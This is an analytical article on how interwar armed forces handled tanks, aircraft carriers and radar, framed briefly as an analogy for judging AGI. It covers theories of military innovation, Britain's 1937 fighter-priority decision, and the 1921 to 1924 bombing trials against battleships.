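# Interwar military innovation in armor, aircraft carriers and radar, and its use as an analogy for AGI

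## The three technologies and the armed forces that faced them

During the interwar period, from the end of the First World War in November 1918 to Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, which brought the United States into the Second, the major armed forces had to decide what to do with tanks, aircraft carriers and radar. For most of that time they had no large war in which to test them, and they made different decisions. From 1939 onward they learned in combat, with heavy losses, how good those decisions had been. More recently, the period has served as an analogy for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which defense ministries also have to judge before any large war has tested it. AGI usually means AI that matches or exceeds humans across most cognitive work, though definitions differ.

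Judging a weapon in peacetime is hard. In *Two Lectures*, the military historian Murray (2002) borrows his colleague Michael Howard's comparison to a surgeon who stops operating on people, spends two or three decades with books and rubber dummies, and then returns to the operating theater. Officers between the wars were in roughly that position, except that their weapons also kept changing in the meantime.

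### What the machines did

A tank is an armored vehicle on tracks that carries a gun, machine guns or both. The tracks spread its weight, so it can cross mud, barbed wire and trenches where wheels would stick, and the armor stops rifle and machine-gun bullets. The British army first used tanks in September 1916 on the Western Front, where wire, trenches and machine guns had held up the infantry. By the end of the war, tanks could help infantry through a trench line reasonably well, but they moved at about walking pace and broke down constantly, and their crews could hardly see out or talk to anyone outside. Armies in 1919 therefore had decent evidence that tanks were useful for this job, but almost none that they could drive for days through the enemy's rear, as their advocates soon wanted.

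Experience with tanks was also very uneven, and Germany had hardly any. According to the notes in *Armament, munitions and material*, the U.S. State Department's annotated text of the peace treaty's arms chapter, Germany handed over 59 tanks after the war, along with 15,714 fighters and bombers. The figures come from a speech Hitler gave in March 1935. He had a strong motive to make the total look large, so the number of tanks is probably not an understatement.

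An aircraft carrier is a warship whose sole purpose is to launch and land aircraft. It turns into the wind so that aircraft need a shorter run to take off, and crews store and repair them in a hangar below the flight deck. The heaviest guns of the time could hit a ship perhaps fifteen or twenty miles away, while aircraft could search for and attack one far beyond the horizon. In 1919 this advantage was still mostly unproven. In September 1918 the Royal Navy had commissioned HMS Argus, the first carrier with a flat deck from end to end, but this was too late for it to fight in the First World War, and no aircraft had yet sunk a battleship.

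The word radar is short for "radio detection and ranging", as WTOP's *American 250 radar the technology that took surprise out of war* (2026) explains. A transmitter sends out a burst of radio waves, a ship or aircraft reflects a little of it, and a receiver picks up the echo. Radio waves travel at the speed of light, so the delay gives the distance:

distance = (speed of light × delay) / 2

The division by two accounts for the waves travelling out and back. An echo from an aircraft 60 miles away returns after about 0.64 thousandths of a second. Its angle of arrival gives the aircraft's direction, and with more work the operator can estimate height and how many aircraft there are. A defender with radar can therefore find aircraft before anyone can see or hear them, at night and through cloud.

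In 1919 no armed force had radar, although the idea was not new. By 1904 Christian Hülsmeyer, a young German, had patented a "telemobiloscope" that detected objects by their radio reflections at up to about five kilometers (Beyerchen, 1996, *From radio to radar*). He offered it to shipping lines as a way to avoid collisions. They were impressed by the demonstrations but did not buy it.

Thirty years later several countries were experimenting at once. The US Naval Research Laboratory demonstrated a practical system in 1934, according to WTOP. In Britain the radio engineer Robert Watson-Watt gave the Air Ministry a first satisfactory demonstration early in 1935, and by July his team could detect aircraft forty miles away, as Cortes (2026), in *The Strategy of the Boffins*, relates. (Cortes prints the year of the first demonstration as 1934, but he also has the committee that sponsored it forming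 in January 1935, so 1934 must be a slip.)

Murray argues that almost every major change of the Second World War had appeared in early form by November 1918, including carrier warfare and combined arms, the practice of making tanks, infantry, artillery, engineers and aircraft fight together so that each covers the others' weaknesses. He names airborne assault as the only exception, but radar seems to be another, which sets it apart from tanks and carriers. An officer who doubted tanks in 1925 could argue from the battles of 1918, but in 1935 the only evidence about radar came from some calculations and a few trials.

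### Seven powers and their limits

The seven countries with the industry and armed forces to make these choices on a large scale were Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Soviet Union and the United States, and all of them faced constraints on what they could choose.

Germany had the tightest limits, at least on paper. The Treaty of Versailles of 1919, quoted in the U.S. State Department's *Effectives and cadres of the German Army*, capped its army at 100,000 men, in at most seven infantry and three cavalry divisions. Other articles, which the French Senate reprints, abolished conscription and forbade Germany any military or naval air force. Article 171 banned the manufacture and import of tanks and armored cars. German officers tried to get around these limits by covering cars with plywood to stand in for tanks and using motorcycles to represent aircraft, which Murray dates from 1919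 to 1932. Murray also thinks the limits pushed the army toward mobility, because a small force facing the French and their eastern allies could not hope to win by numbers. Hitler became chancellor in January 1933 and rearmed, first in secret. In March 1935 his government announced that Germany had an air force again, according to the U.S. State Department's *Air clauses*.

In the Washington naval treaty of February 1922, the five main victors agreed to limit the total tonnage of capital ships in each navy. Capital ships were battleships and battlecruisers, the types by which navies measured their strength. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. Carriers had a separate allowance, and Japan's was three-fifths of Britain's or America's, the same ratio as for capital ships. The figures below come from the official text that the UK Foreign Office (1924)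 published and from the copy at HistoryCentral.

| Power | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The totals for capital ships were below what most of the signatories already had, so they had to scrap ships. This gave navies a good reason to convert half-built battlecruisers into carriers instead of scrapping them, a side effect that the U.S. Navy describes as perhaps unintended. A large carrier in a fleet of the late 1920s is therefore weak evidence that its admirals believed in carriers, since some of them may only have wanted to avoid wasting a hull. In the London treaty of 1930, the signatories also agreed to lay down no replacement capital ships from 1931 to 1936 (NavWeaps, *International Treaty for the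 Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*).

The Soviet Union was not a party to the Versailles or Washington treaties. Its industry limited its armed forces, because it had to recover from revolution and civil war before it could build modern weapons in large numbers.

Britain added a limit of its own, which historians call the Ten Year Rule. From 1919 to 1932 the government told the services to plan their budgets on the assumption that the country would fight no major war for ten years. An official drawing up estimates in 1931 therefore had to assume peace until 1941. The assumption was reasonable in 1919 and correct for a while, but the rule made no allowance for the time a service needs to recover once the assumption fails. Cortes puts the Royal Air Force (RAF) at about 800 aircraft in 1934, and the German air force at almost 2,000 a year later.

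In July 1934, during the Depression, the British government found fifty million pounds for rearmament and gave the air force first claim on it, reasoning that Germany could threaten Britain soonest from the air. The British army had to wait until the spring of 1939 for substantial funding. By Murray's dates, American rearmament began later than Britain's, in 1938 for the navy, September 1939 for the army's air arm and the summer of 1940 for the rest of the army. The German army had more than six years to prepare for war, whereas American soldiers were in major combat in North Africa two years and four months after their army began to rearm.

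Differences in how these forces performed in 1940 or 1942 partly reflect differences in money and time, but money does not necessarily explain everything. Murray rates the American record between the wars as the best of any nation, despite some of the smallest budgets, and credits education, experiment and leadership. He was lecturing to an American military audience at the Pentagon, which may have slightly influenced his verdict, but the general point that poorly funded services can think well seems sound.

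### Innovation, and five things that "recognizing" a technology can mean

Doctrine is an armed force's agreed account of how it will fight. What the force buys, how it organizes its units and what it practices all depend on it. An army whose doctrine has tanks accompany infantry will want slow, heavily armored tanks and will spread them among its infantry divisions. Under a different doctrine, the same army could spend the same money on fast tanks and group them in their own divisions.

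A military innovation is a major change in how a service fights, in both its organization and its doctrine, whether or not the change is for the better. However, Kuo (2021), in *The Promise and Surprising Peril of Military Innovation*, cites a review of the field in which Adam Grissom found that researchers tacitly counted a change as an innovation only if it made a force more effective in battle. Under that definition every innovation is a success, so comparing past cases can't show whether a peacetime service was wise to change.

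Kuo's own example is the tank. The British and German armies both innovated by creating new armored forces between the wars. The Germans combined tanks with the other arms. The British built brigades almost entirely of tanks and expected them to fight with virtually no support, and these brigades did badly.

When people say that a country "recognized" the tank or "missed" radar, they often treat at least five different things as one. Somebody has to invent the device or discover the effect behind it, and somebody has to notice that it has a military use. The service has to adopt it, which means buying it in useful numbers and can happen without any change in how the service fights. The service also has to write doctrine for it. And it has to integrate the technology with communications, command, training and the other arms so that they work as one system.

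A force can be early at one of these and late at the next:

- In 1932 engineers at Britain's General Post Office reported that passing aircraft disturbed their radio signals, and according to Cortes the report lay forgotten until Watson-Watt's colleague Arnold Wilkins remembered it while the two men were answering an Air Ministry inquiry.
- At the end of 1923 players in a war game at the US Naval War College commanded an American fleet with five carriers, at a time when the real navy, by Murray's account, did not have one in operation.
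- The Royal Navy had its first flat-decked carrier in 1918, yet by 1941 the Japanese and American navies had worked out how to put far more aircraft into a single strike.
- The British army wrote new doctrine for its tanks and then failed to tie them to infantry and artillery.

The steps can also come in a different order. German officers worked out mobile warfare with plywood tanks, so their doctrine was years ahead of their purchases. The RAF began exercises on how to guide fighters with radar information before engineers had finished the prototype of the first working station. This may be partly why Britain entered the air battles of 1940 with what Lynch (2019) calls the world's first integrated air defense system.

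Much of the argument about who was "first" arises because people have different steps in mind. *Technological Innovation During Protracted War* (2015), a study that the Pentagon released, places the United States behind both Britain and Germany in radar research and development between the wars, partly because the work lacked central direction. This can be true even though American engineers had a practical radar in 1934.

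Beyerchen gives three reasons why Hülsmeyer failed to sell his device. Shipping lines had little capital to spare, they already had wireless telegraphy, which met the needs they knew about, and it took real imagination to see what something so new was for. Beyerchen observes that tight budgets and tolerable existing tools are nearly always present, so they cannot explain why one invention waits and another does not. In his view, the timing depends on whether laymen can picture the use. This is plausible for 1904, but it is harder to test as a general rule, because the evidence that people had enough imagination tends to be that they bought the invention.

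### The standard comparative study

Most later writing on the period relies on *Military innovation in the interwar period*, a collection edited by Murray and Millett (1996). The book began in the early 1990s, when Andrew Marshall asked the two historians to examine how military organizations had innovated, or failed to, between the wars. Marshall directed the Office of Net Assessment, the Pentagon's small office for long-range comparisons of military power. The book has since become part of officers' education, and the Australian Army lists it as mandatory reading for lieutenant colonels and senior warrant officers.

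Seven of the book's chapters each follow one way of fighting in three countries. The subjects are armored warfare, amphibious assault, strategic bombing, close air support, the aircraft carrier, the submarine and radar. Three more chapters look for patterns across the cases. Because the technology within a chapter is roughly the same, differences in outcome must come from strategy, money, geography or the way the services ran themselves. Three countries per chapter are too few to separate those causes cleanly, but the comparison does rule out the explanation that technology alone determined the outcome.

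*Military Innovation in the Interwar Period* covers Britain in all seven case chapters, the United States in six, Germany in five, Japan in two and France in one. Italy and the Soviet Union have no case study, and the Soviet omission limits the book's use for studying tanks, given how many the Soviet Union built. The subjects are also ones that turned out to matter in the Second World War. A device that several armies backed in 1930 and dropped in 1938 would not have earned a chapter, so the book is better at showing how services missed useful innovations than at showing how often they were right to wait. Murray warns more generally that historians who work backward from a famous victory easily find the decisions that led to it and leave out the arguments, the accidents and the alternatives that looked just as possible at the time.

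In the closing chapter, *Military innovation in peacetime*, Barry Watts and Murray ask how long it took to turn a vague idea of a better way to fight into something a force could use in combat. They also ask whether individuals or groups mattered more, and whether it makes sense to separate a reformer from the organization around him. Scholars have competing theories about this, which credit quite different people with the same successes.

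## Explanations of why armed forces change in peacetime

Most theories of military innovation start from the question of why a service would change in peacetime, when no enemy punishes it for keeping its old habits and the officers in charge reached their rank by being good at the existing way of fighting. Somebody needs both a reason to change things and the power to do it, and scholars disagree about who that is. Adam Grissom's 2006 review sorted their answers into four schools, which Griffin (2017), in *Military Innovation Studies*, lists as relations between civilians and the military, politics between the services, politics within a service, and culture. In 2010 Michael Horowitz added an explanation of which countries can copy an innovation once somebody has shown that it works.

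### Five explanations

In *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), the political scientist Barry Posen assumes that armed forces are bureaucracies that dislike upheaval and prefer offensive doctrines. In his account, civilian leaders usually do not interfere with doctrine, but they intervene when a foreign threat sufficiently alarms them. Because they lack the expertise to write doctrine themselves, they work through officers with unconventional ideas, whom Posen calls mavericks. If he is right, services should change little while their governments feel safe. A major change in a quiet period, or in a dangerous period without pressure from outside the service, would count against the theory.

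Rosen (1994), in *Winning the Next War* (first published in 1991), attributes change mainly to senior officers instead. In his account, a service contains several branches, such as gunnery and aviation in a navy, which argue about how to win the next war. Change begins when respected senior officers conclude that the strategic situation has shifted and develop what Rosen calls a new theory of victory. To make the change last, they need a promotion pathway that lets officers who specialize in the new way of fighting reach high rank. Haelig, in *Contemporary American Military Innovation*, notes that on this view civilians have little direct input, and change is slow because it has to wait for junior officers to rise. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Thoughts from Stephen Rosen's "New Ways of War"* (2014), a commentary on an earlier Rosen essay, describes the pace as generational. A service that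 changed lastingly within a few years on a minister's orders, or without promoting its specialists above major, would count against Rosen's account.

Other scholars look at competition between services. Armies, navies and air forces draw on the same budget and some of their missions overlap, so each has a reason to offer the government something its rivals can't provide, or can't provide as cheaply. Haelig reports the argument that this works better than rivalry inside a service, because the services have roughly equal influence and none can silence another. Much of the evidence comes from American Cold War weapons programs, but Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF) in the early 1920s also fits well. In January 1921, according to Jordan's *The Air Defence of Great Britain*, senior officials and politicians were suggesting that the RAF was an extravagance unless it could take over some army and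 navy work for less money. Its chief, Hugh Trenchard, set out to show that it could. By 1922, as Alexander relates in *‘Despised and Neglected’?*, eight squadrons and two companies of armored cars had replaced two army divisions in Iraq.

The competition model predicts that a service with no rival for its mission will change more slowly than one that has to defend its share. But two services can block each other when both want to control the same weapon. Unless the theorist specifies beforehand which kind of rivalry helps, the model can explain either outcome.

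Elizabeth Kier's *Imagining War* (1997) is about organizational culture, meaning the beliefs that officers absorb from their service and use to interpret everything else. Because of these beliefs, two armies can draw different conclusions from the same facts. In Kier's main case, French officers assumed that short-service conscripts could only fight defensively, and officers with other beliefs might have drawn a different lesson from the same conscription law. Dima Adamsky's *The Culture of Military Innovation* (2010) compares how the United States, the Soviet Union and Israel handled the military uses of information technology. According to Griffin's summary, the Americans built the new systems, but the Soviets were the first to see that they changed the character of war, although they were the least able to keep up. The Israelis were the first to use the systems, in a narrowly tactical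 way.

Historians can test a cultural theory by describing an army's culture first, predicting its doctrine from that description, and checking whether the prediction was right. The theory becomes untestable if they do what may be tempting and infer a defensive culture from the doctrine itself, because any doctrine would then fit the theory.

Horowitz's *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) examines whether other countries adopt a military innovation after its first success. Adoption here includes reorganizing the force to use the innovation as well as buying the equipment. Horowitz considers how much the innovation costs and how much it disrupts the organization that takes it up. He predicts that rich countries will quickly copy an expensive innovation that fits existing habits, and that flexible organizations will copy a cheap but disruptive one whether or not they are rich. If an innovation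 is both expensive and disruptive, as carrier warfare was, he expects few countries to manage it and the pioneers to keep their lead for a long time. A poor country with a rigid navy that quickly built an effective carrier force would be evidence against his theory. He says less about why a force would want an innovation or whether adopting it would be wise.

### The British fighter decision of December 1937

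Posen and Rosen both use British air defense as a case but interpret it in opposite ways. Trenchard and the chiefs who followed him preferred bombers, believing that the best defense was to bomb the enemy harder. Yet fighters defended the country in 1940, so someone must have given them enough priority before then. According to Alexander, Posen holds that the government imposed a defensive strategy on the RAF, first by starting work on radar and then by putting fighters first from 1937, with help from an outsider, Hugh Dowding, the head of Fighter Command. Rosen replies that the RAF's own leaders had backed a gradual development of air defense since 1923. The historian John Ferris goes further and argues that this long preparation made the Battle of Britain a walk-over.

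The decision most often credited to civilians is the one by Thomas Inskip, the Minister for the Co-ordination of Defence, to give priority to fighters. Neville Chamberlain had started a review of the whole defense program because its cost kept growing, and Inskip had to make the program affordable. The Strategy Bridge's *Innovation Determinants of the World's First Integrated Air Defense System* calls the resulting change "a colossal shift" and dates serious innovation in air defense from it.

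Inskip made his first report, *Defence Expenditure in Future Years* (1937), on 15 December. A week later the Cabinet approved most of his proposals but reached no final decision on air force expansion. It told him to continue along the same lines and consult the air minister. His follow-up of February 1938, also titled *Defence Expenditure in Future Years* (UK Cabinet, 1938), compares three plans for the air force at home. Scheme F was roughly the program already in force. Scheme J was what the Air Ministry, which ran the RAF, had asked for, and Scheme K was the ministry's revision of J after Inskip's first report. The aircraft figures in the table are for first-line strength, which excludes reserves, and the last row is calculated from the two above it.

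| | Scheme F | Scheme J | Scheme K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total air spending, 1937–41 (£ million) | 467.5 | 650 | 567.5 |
| Fighters | 420 | 532 | 532 |
| Bombers | 1,022 | 1,442 | 1,350 |
| Bombers per fighter | 2.4 | 2.7 | 2.5 |

Inskip did not add a single fighter to what the Air Ministry wanted. The ministry had asked for 532, and he left that number alone while the bombers lost 92. Even then, Scheme K had slightly more bombers per fighter than the program it was meant to replace. The bomber figure also still followed the old idea of matching Germany, since the ministry expected the Germans to have 1,350 long-range bombers by the summer of 1938. (The British would reach that number, with full crews and reserves, only in 1941.)

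The reserves reflected the shift in priority. The Air Staff, the RAF's senior planners, estimated that once war broke out, it would take about six months before British factories could replace aircraft as fast as the squadrons lost them, and that output during that time would cover only about two months of losses. They therefore wanted a reserve to cover the other four months, or 16 weeks. Scheme K kept the full reserve for fighter squadrons but cut it to about nine weeks for the other operational squadrons.

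The planners objected in writing, warning that they would have to either hold the bombers back from the start or attack at full strength for a limited time and then have almost no offensive power left. So the cut damaged the bomber force in a way that a count of aircraft doesn't show.

This partly supports Posen. Inskip, a civilian minister in a country that felt threatened, made the airmen protect fighters at the expense of the bombers they preferred. But he did not need a maverick, because the Air Ministry itself had supplied the number of fighters. He also wanted to limit spending. The Cabinet had aimed to keep defense spending for 1937–41 within £1,500 million, but the services' forecasts, with related items, had reached nearly £2,000 million. Inskip regarded economic stability as part of the country's defenses and proposed a ceiling of £1,650 million. Britain was rearming because of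 the German threat, but the Treasury influenced the shape of Scheme K at least as much as the threat did.

The events of 1934, when the Cabinet first found money to rearm, fit Posen's argument better. Two senior officials, Robert Vansittart of the Foreign Office and Warren Fisher of the Treasury, wanted 25 more squadrons for air defense, and the chiefs of the armed services resisted. Edward Ellington, by then chief of the air staff, wrote that he would accept no increase in defense at the expense of offense until the RAF had completed the 52 squadrons planned in 1923. He saw no need for more than the 17 fighter squadrons in that plan. At Chamberlain's urging, the Cabinet overruled him. Its new plan would expand the home force from 28 to 41 bomber squadrons and from 13 to 28 fighter squadrons, three of them meant to go abroad with the army. Alexander calls the change in proportions marginal,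 but it looks larger on his own figures. The 1923 plan had two bomber squadrons for every fighter squadron, and the new plan had about one and a half.

Cabinet papers are the natural evidence for Posen's reading, since they show ministers and officials arguing over totals. The evidence for Rosen's is more in the air force's own plans, meeting minutes and reports on exercises. Alexander's account of these records begins with a joint air force and army committee that designed a defense of London in 1922–23, modeled on the one used against German bombers in 1917–18. The committee laid out a fighting zone 15 miles deep, divided among nine fighter squadrons, and asked for 264 anti-aircraft guns and 672 searchlights. The army had the equipment in store but could not man it.

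In July 1923 Trenchard met his senior commanders to plan the larger force of 52 squadrons. He wanted 39 bomber and 13 fighter squadrons, and compared air war to a football match, which a team can't win by only defending its goal. His four air vice-marshals in Britain argued for between 14 and 20 fighter squadrons, and he settled on 17. So even Trenchard compromised, a point Jordan also makes against the popular story in which Dowding, Inskip and Watson-Watt overcame an air staff with only one idea.

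The RAF practiced its air defense plans in exercises. In 1928 only nine of 57 daylight raids evaded the defenses, and in 1931 fighters intercepted 83 percent of daylight raids and 46 percent of night raids on London. These results deserve some caution, because nobody was shooting and cloud could still hide the bombers. By 1933 new bombers were also becoming too fast for ground observers to give enough warning. Alexander quotes Posen's remark that before 1934 "almost nothing of any use had been done". This may be fair about long-range warning, where trials with giant sound detectors had gone poorly, but it is wrong about air defense as a whole. When ministers intervened in 1934, the RAF already had a single commander for the fighters, guns and searchlights, a dedicated telephone network and regular exercises.

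Alexander was a serving RAF officer, and both he and Jordan published in the RAF's journal. Both also draw on Ferris, so the three are not independent sources. Still, the plans and exercises are documented, and anyone who thinks the RAF was obsessed with bombers has to explain why it kept working on fighters for so long.

Rosen is right about the continuity, but there is less evidence for his promotion pathway. Several senior officers had experience of air defense. John Higgins had been deputy to the commander of London's defenses in 1917–18, John Steel had helped to write the plan of 1922–23, and Robert Brooke-Popham had commanded the fighters before he took charge of all air defense. However, Higgins and Steel were already senior in 1923, so they had not risen through a new career route, and Steel went on to lead Bomber Command in 1936. This suggests that work on fighters did not harm an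 officer's career, rather than that fighter specialists had their own promotion path.

Civilians had also started much of the work that the airmen continued. A German raid on London in June 1917 killed 162 people, and the War Cabinet responded by putting the city's defenses under one commander and then founding the RAF. In 1922 and 1923 two more governments ordered a home defense force because they feared French bombers. So ministers returned to air defense usually when they feared foreign bombers, and officers worked out how to organize it.

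Rosen's reading holds up better for December 1937. Inskip protected a fighter program that the air force had developed and asked for. Without Inskip, the airmen might have taken some of the cuts from the fighters, judging by Ellington's stand three years earlier, but that is a guess. The civilians in Posen's account deserve a good deal of the credit for Britain having so many fighter squadrons by 1940, as distinct from knowing how to use them, and 1934 is better evidence of this than 1937.

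### Why a handful of cases cannot decide among them

British air defense fits all five explanations to some degree, so its success can't show which of them is true. Britain faced a threat and had worried ministers, as Posen requires, and it had senior officers who believed in fighters. The RAF had to justify its existence to a government that also paid for an army and a navy. A cultural theorist could point to the RAF's tradition of defending London. Roughly as Horowitz would expect, Britain could afford the aircraft, and radar disrupted less there than it might have elsewhere because the organization already existed.

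More cases would help, but few exist. Seven powers and three technologies make only 21 cases. If each of the five explanations is reduced to one condition that is either present or absent, there are 32 possible combinations, so at least 11 would have no matching case even if all 21 were studied. The cases are also not independent, since the British ones share a treasury and the services of different countries watched each other.

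The theories came partly from these same interwar cases, so their fit with the cases is weak evidence for them. Posen built his theory on British, French and German doctrine between the wars, and Kier used the French and British armies of the same years. The history is also disputed. Griffin points out that Robert Doughty's respected account of French doctrine differs in important respects from both Kier's and Posen's, so two careful researchers could classify the same country differently.

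One well-documented decision can refute a narrow claim, such as that Inskip gave the RAF its fighters, but it can't show that civilian pressure matters more than promotion pathways in general. Showing that requires cases where one was present and the other absent.

Scholars have made little effort to test the theories against each other. Griffin finds the advocates of the four schools "remarkably conflict-averse", inclined to add to each other's explanations rather than attack them. Adamsky takes care to say that his work is compatible with theories about outside threats. Kier writes that culture "has causal autonomy" but later qualifies the claim. Griffin attributes this to the field's practical focus, since many researchers work for or with armed forces that want useful advice more than a winning theory. Haelig, for example, recommends combining the theories, and cites a 1994 study by Captain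 Bradd Hayes of the US Navy for the Office of Net Assessment, which found that no one theory dominated. That may be sensible for a planner, but someone who can choose a different theory for each case will always find one that fits, so a failed prediction no longer counts against any of them.

All of these theories may also leave out something important. Grissom complained that the four schools look mostly at change from the top down, through ministers and senior officers, but some changes start with the people using the equipment. During the Spanish Civil War, German crews turned their 88-millimeter anti-aircraft guns on tanks, a use that the German army's 1937 review of anti-tank weapons dismissed. Researchers have since studied many such improvisations in wartime, but Griffin notes that few good studies exist of learning from below in peacetime. He leaves open whether such learning is rare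 or has just received little study.

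## Sound calibration and costly conservatism, tested on the battleship before 1941

A forecaster is well calibrated if things happen about as often as the forecaster predicts. If it rains on roughly 70 percent of the days for which a weather service gives a 70 percent chance of rain, those forecasts are well calibrated. If it rains on only 40 percent of those days, the forecasts are overconfident. A single day can't show whether the forecasts are well calibrated, because a 70 percent chance of rain is compatible with both rain and sunshine.

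Most decisions about weapons, like that single day, provide only one outcome to judge by. The US Navy made one set of choices about what to build and then fought one war with Japan, and its admirals seldom attached probabilities to their opinions. An officer who expected in 1925 that battleships would decide the next war at sea was wrong, but he may still have judged the evidence available at the time well.

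For armed forces, sound calibration therefore has to be defined more loosely, as confidence in a technology that matches the evidence available at the time and changes with it. Historians can check what officers could have known at a given date, how sure they claimed to be, and whether new results changed their minds. They can also check whether officers gathered the evidence they could easily have obtained.

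### When a new weapon is worth backing

Suppose a navy could move most of its building money from battleships to carriers. Let p be the chance that carriers can do the job, G the gain if they can and L the loss if they can't, both measured against carrying on as before. On average the switch pays if p × G is larger than (1 − p) × L, which rearranges to a threshold:

p > L / (L + G)

To use invented numbers, if G is 40 and L is 60, the navy should switch only if p is above 0.6. If its officers put p at 0.4, switching would lose 20 on average (0.4 × 40 − 0.6 × 60), so they should hold back, even though there is a 40 percent chance that they will later be criticized for it.

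Suppose the same officers could run a trial that costs 2 and gives the right answer 80 percent of the time. A good result would raise p to about 0.73, above the threshold, and a bad one would lower it to about 0.14. If they switch only after a good result, they gain 3.6 on average after subtracting the cost of the trial. The trial can therefore be worth running even when the officers are right not to switch without it.

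The officers could also hedge by building a few carriers and keeping the battleships. If this gains 15 when carriers work and loses 5 when they don't, the threshold falls to 0.25, and the officers' 0.4 is enough. A hedge lowers the threshold only if it reduces the loss by a larger proportion than the gain, since halving both would leave the threshold unchanged. Building a few carriers plausibly does this, because the navy learns how to use them and still has its battleships if the carriers don't work.

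The formula is crude. It treats "works" as yes or no and p as independent of the navy's own efforts, although carriers are unlikely to work for a navy that never practices with them. Averages may also be a poor guide if L includes losing the country. But the formula separates how likely officers thought success was from how much they stood to lose, and people arguing about conservatism often confuse the two.

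There are then four possible verdicts on a decision:

| | Evidence at the time favored backing the weapon | Evidence at the time favored waiting |
|---|---|---|
| The service backed it | Right adoption | Costly enthusiasm |
| The service held back | Costly conservatism | Right restraint |

Conservatism counts as "costly" only if the service also suffered serious harm. That depends partly on luck, since a navy could ignore good evidence and never have to fight, or have good reasons to wait and still lose ships.

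The hard part is deciding whether a case shows sound calibration or costly conservatism. Hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was more foreseeable than it was, makes sound calibration look like costly conservatism. Someone who knows about Pearl Harbor will see a 1921 photograph of a battleship capsizing under bombs as a warning that the admirals ignored. The usual remedy is to compare what officers claimed at each date with the evidence available by then, but this is only partly effective.

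### Mitchell's bombs and the Ostfriesland

Battleship primacy was the belief that battleships would decide any war at sea and that the rest of the fleet existed to support them. This belief gave battleships the first claim on funding and the central place in battle plans. The most famous challenge came from Brigadier General William "Billy" Mitchell, assistant chief of the US Army Air Service, who toured the country in 1921 saying that aircraft could sink battleships and would make armies and surface navies obsolete.

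The Navy had to destroy several surrendered German warships, and it invited the Army to help bomb them off Virginia that summer. Alfred Johnson, who commanded the Navy's aircraft there, recalls in *The Naval Bombing Experiments Off the Virginia Capes* that the Navy planned to start with small bombs and move up to larger ones, with inspectors going aboard between attacks to study the damage, and that Mitchell, on the Army side, wanted to use everything they had and sink the ships as fast as possible.

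The main target was the battleship Ostfriesland. The figures are from *The Naval Bombing Experiments*, an article Johnson (1921) wrote within months of the trials.

| Bombs | Dropped | Direct hits |
|---|---|---|
| 250-pound | 33 | 8 |
| 550-pound | 8 | 4 |
| 600-pound | 11 | 1 |
| 1,000-pound (second day) | 5 | 3 |
| 2,000-pound (second day) | 7 | 0 |

(Johnson's article has "100-pound" for the fourth row, but this must be a misprint, because he later mentions direct hits by bombs of up to 1,000 pounds.)

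The direct hits did little damage, and none got through an armored deck. The bombs that burst in the water alongside did more, because they opened leaks below the waterline. By the second morning the ship was three feet down at the stern, with nobody aboard to pump her out. Then the Army dropped its 2,000-pound bombs. According to Naval Gazing's *Billy Mitchell and the Ostfriesland Part 3*, Mitchell had told his pilots to aim for the water beside the hull and to go first, although the plan gave the Navy the first three drops. One bomb exploded under the port quarter, and the ship rolled over and sank 22 minutes after the attack began. The sinking was spectacular, but it prevented the inspectors from examining the damage.

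The board of officers that watched the trials listed what had made the bombers' job easy. The ship was at anchor and had no crew to control the flooding. Destroyers marked the way from the shore. There were no anti-aircraft guns or defending fighters, the summer weather was ideal, and the bombers flew very low. The board still called the airplane "a powerful weapon of offense". Its list is useful for judging the later evidence, because each item was a reason to doubt that the result would carry over to a real battle.

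A less famous trial with the old American battleship Iowa was more realistic. The Navy steered her by radio on a zigzag course off the coast, and its seaplanes had to find her before bombing her from 4,000 feet. They dropped 80 dummy bombs and scored two hits. Naval Gazing (2019) puts her speed at six knots and suggests that the crews mostly missed because they thought she was going faster. Johnson objected to judging the attack by those two hits, writing that the same pattern of bombs would have hit the Ostfriesland 15 times and that near misses also do damage. Both sides could therefore cite the trial, for a hit rate of 2.5 percent against a target the size of the Iowa or 19 percent against one the size of the Ostfriesland.

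Naval officers who had studied the matter did not really doubt that aircraft could sink an undefended battleship with big enough bombs, but the aircraft had to reach her first. Johnson put the range of heavy land-based bombers at 100 to 200 miles from the coast, and only the lightest aircraft could land on a carrier. A joint board of senior Army and Navy officers kept the battleship as the main type but called the carrier essential to an efficient fleet. It also expected that aircraft with effective bombs would probably fly from carriers one day.

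Some officers wanted to move faster. In February 1921, before the trials, Rear Admiral William Sims, the president of the Naval War College, told a House committee that he would rather put money into carriers right away, and proposed converting six battleships under construction. Horwood and Price (2021), in *'A Fundamental Weapon'*, cite his testimony as evidence that the Navy was learning about aircraft rather than resisting them, although they admit that he did not speak for the whole service. Sims acknowledged that he was making a bet, since torpedoes still tended to break when aircraft dropped them and he was counting on American inventors to fix this. He also refused to predict what his officers would think until they had tested the question in war games.

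### The hull of the Washington and the Eberle Board

In 1923, Army bombers sank two more old battleships, the Virginia and the New Jersey. According to an eyewitness account in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Bombers Against Battleships*, each hull had only two compartments, so the ships sank more easily than a modern ship would have.

A year later the Navy had a much better target, the unfinished battleship Washington, which it had to get rid of under the Washington treaty. Her builders had stopped work when she was 75.9 percent complete, according to *Washington (Battleship No. 47)* (Cressman, 2016). In November 1924 the Navy set off explosions in the water around her to imitate the largest aircraft bombs and submarine torpedoes. Time's *Direct Hits*, a summary of the Navy's report from early 1925, describes flooding in the outer spaces but no break in the inner hull. The ship never leaned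 more than five degrees, and candles on the deck stayed upright and lit. She was still afloat after three bomb charges, two torpedo charges and a three-day gale, with no pumps running. The Navy then sank her with fourteen 14-inch shells.

This was strong evidence against the simplest reading of the Ostfriesland, that any near miss with a big bomb would finish a battleship. But the Navy was testing its own kind of ship, and it kept the details secret, so outsiders could not check where the engineers had placed the charges. Admiral Edward Eberle, the Chief of Naval Operations, explained in Time's *Versunken* that no other country had such results and that the Navy naturally wanted to keep them to itself. Tests on a stationary, unfinished hull also could not show what happens when an explosion wrecks a ship's steering, which turned out to matter a great deal in 1941.

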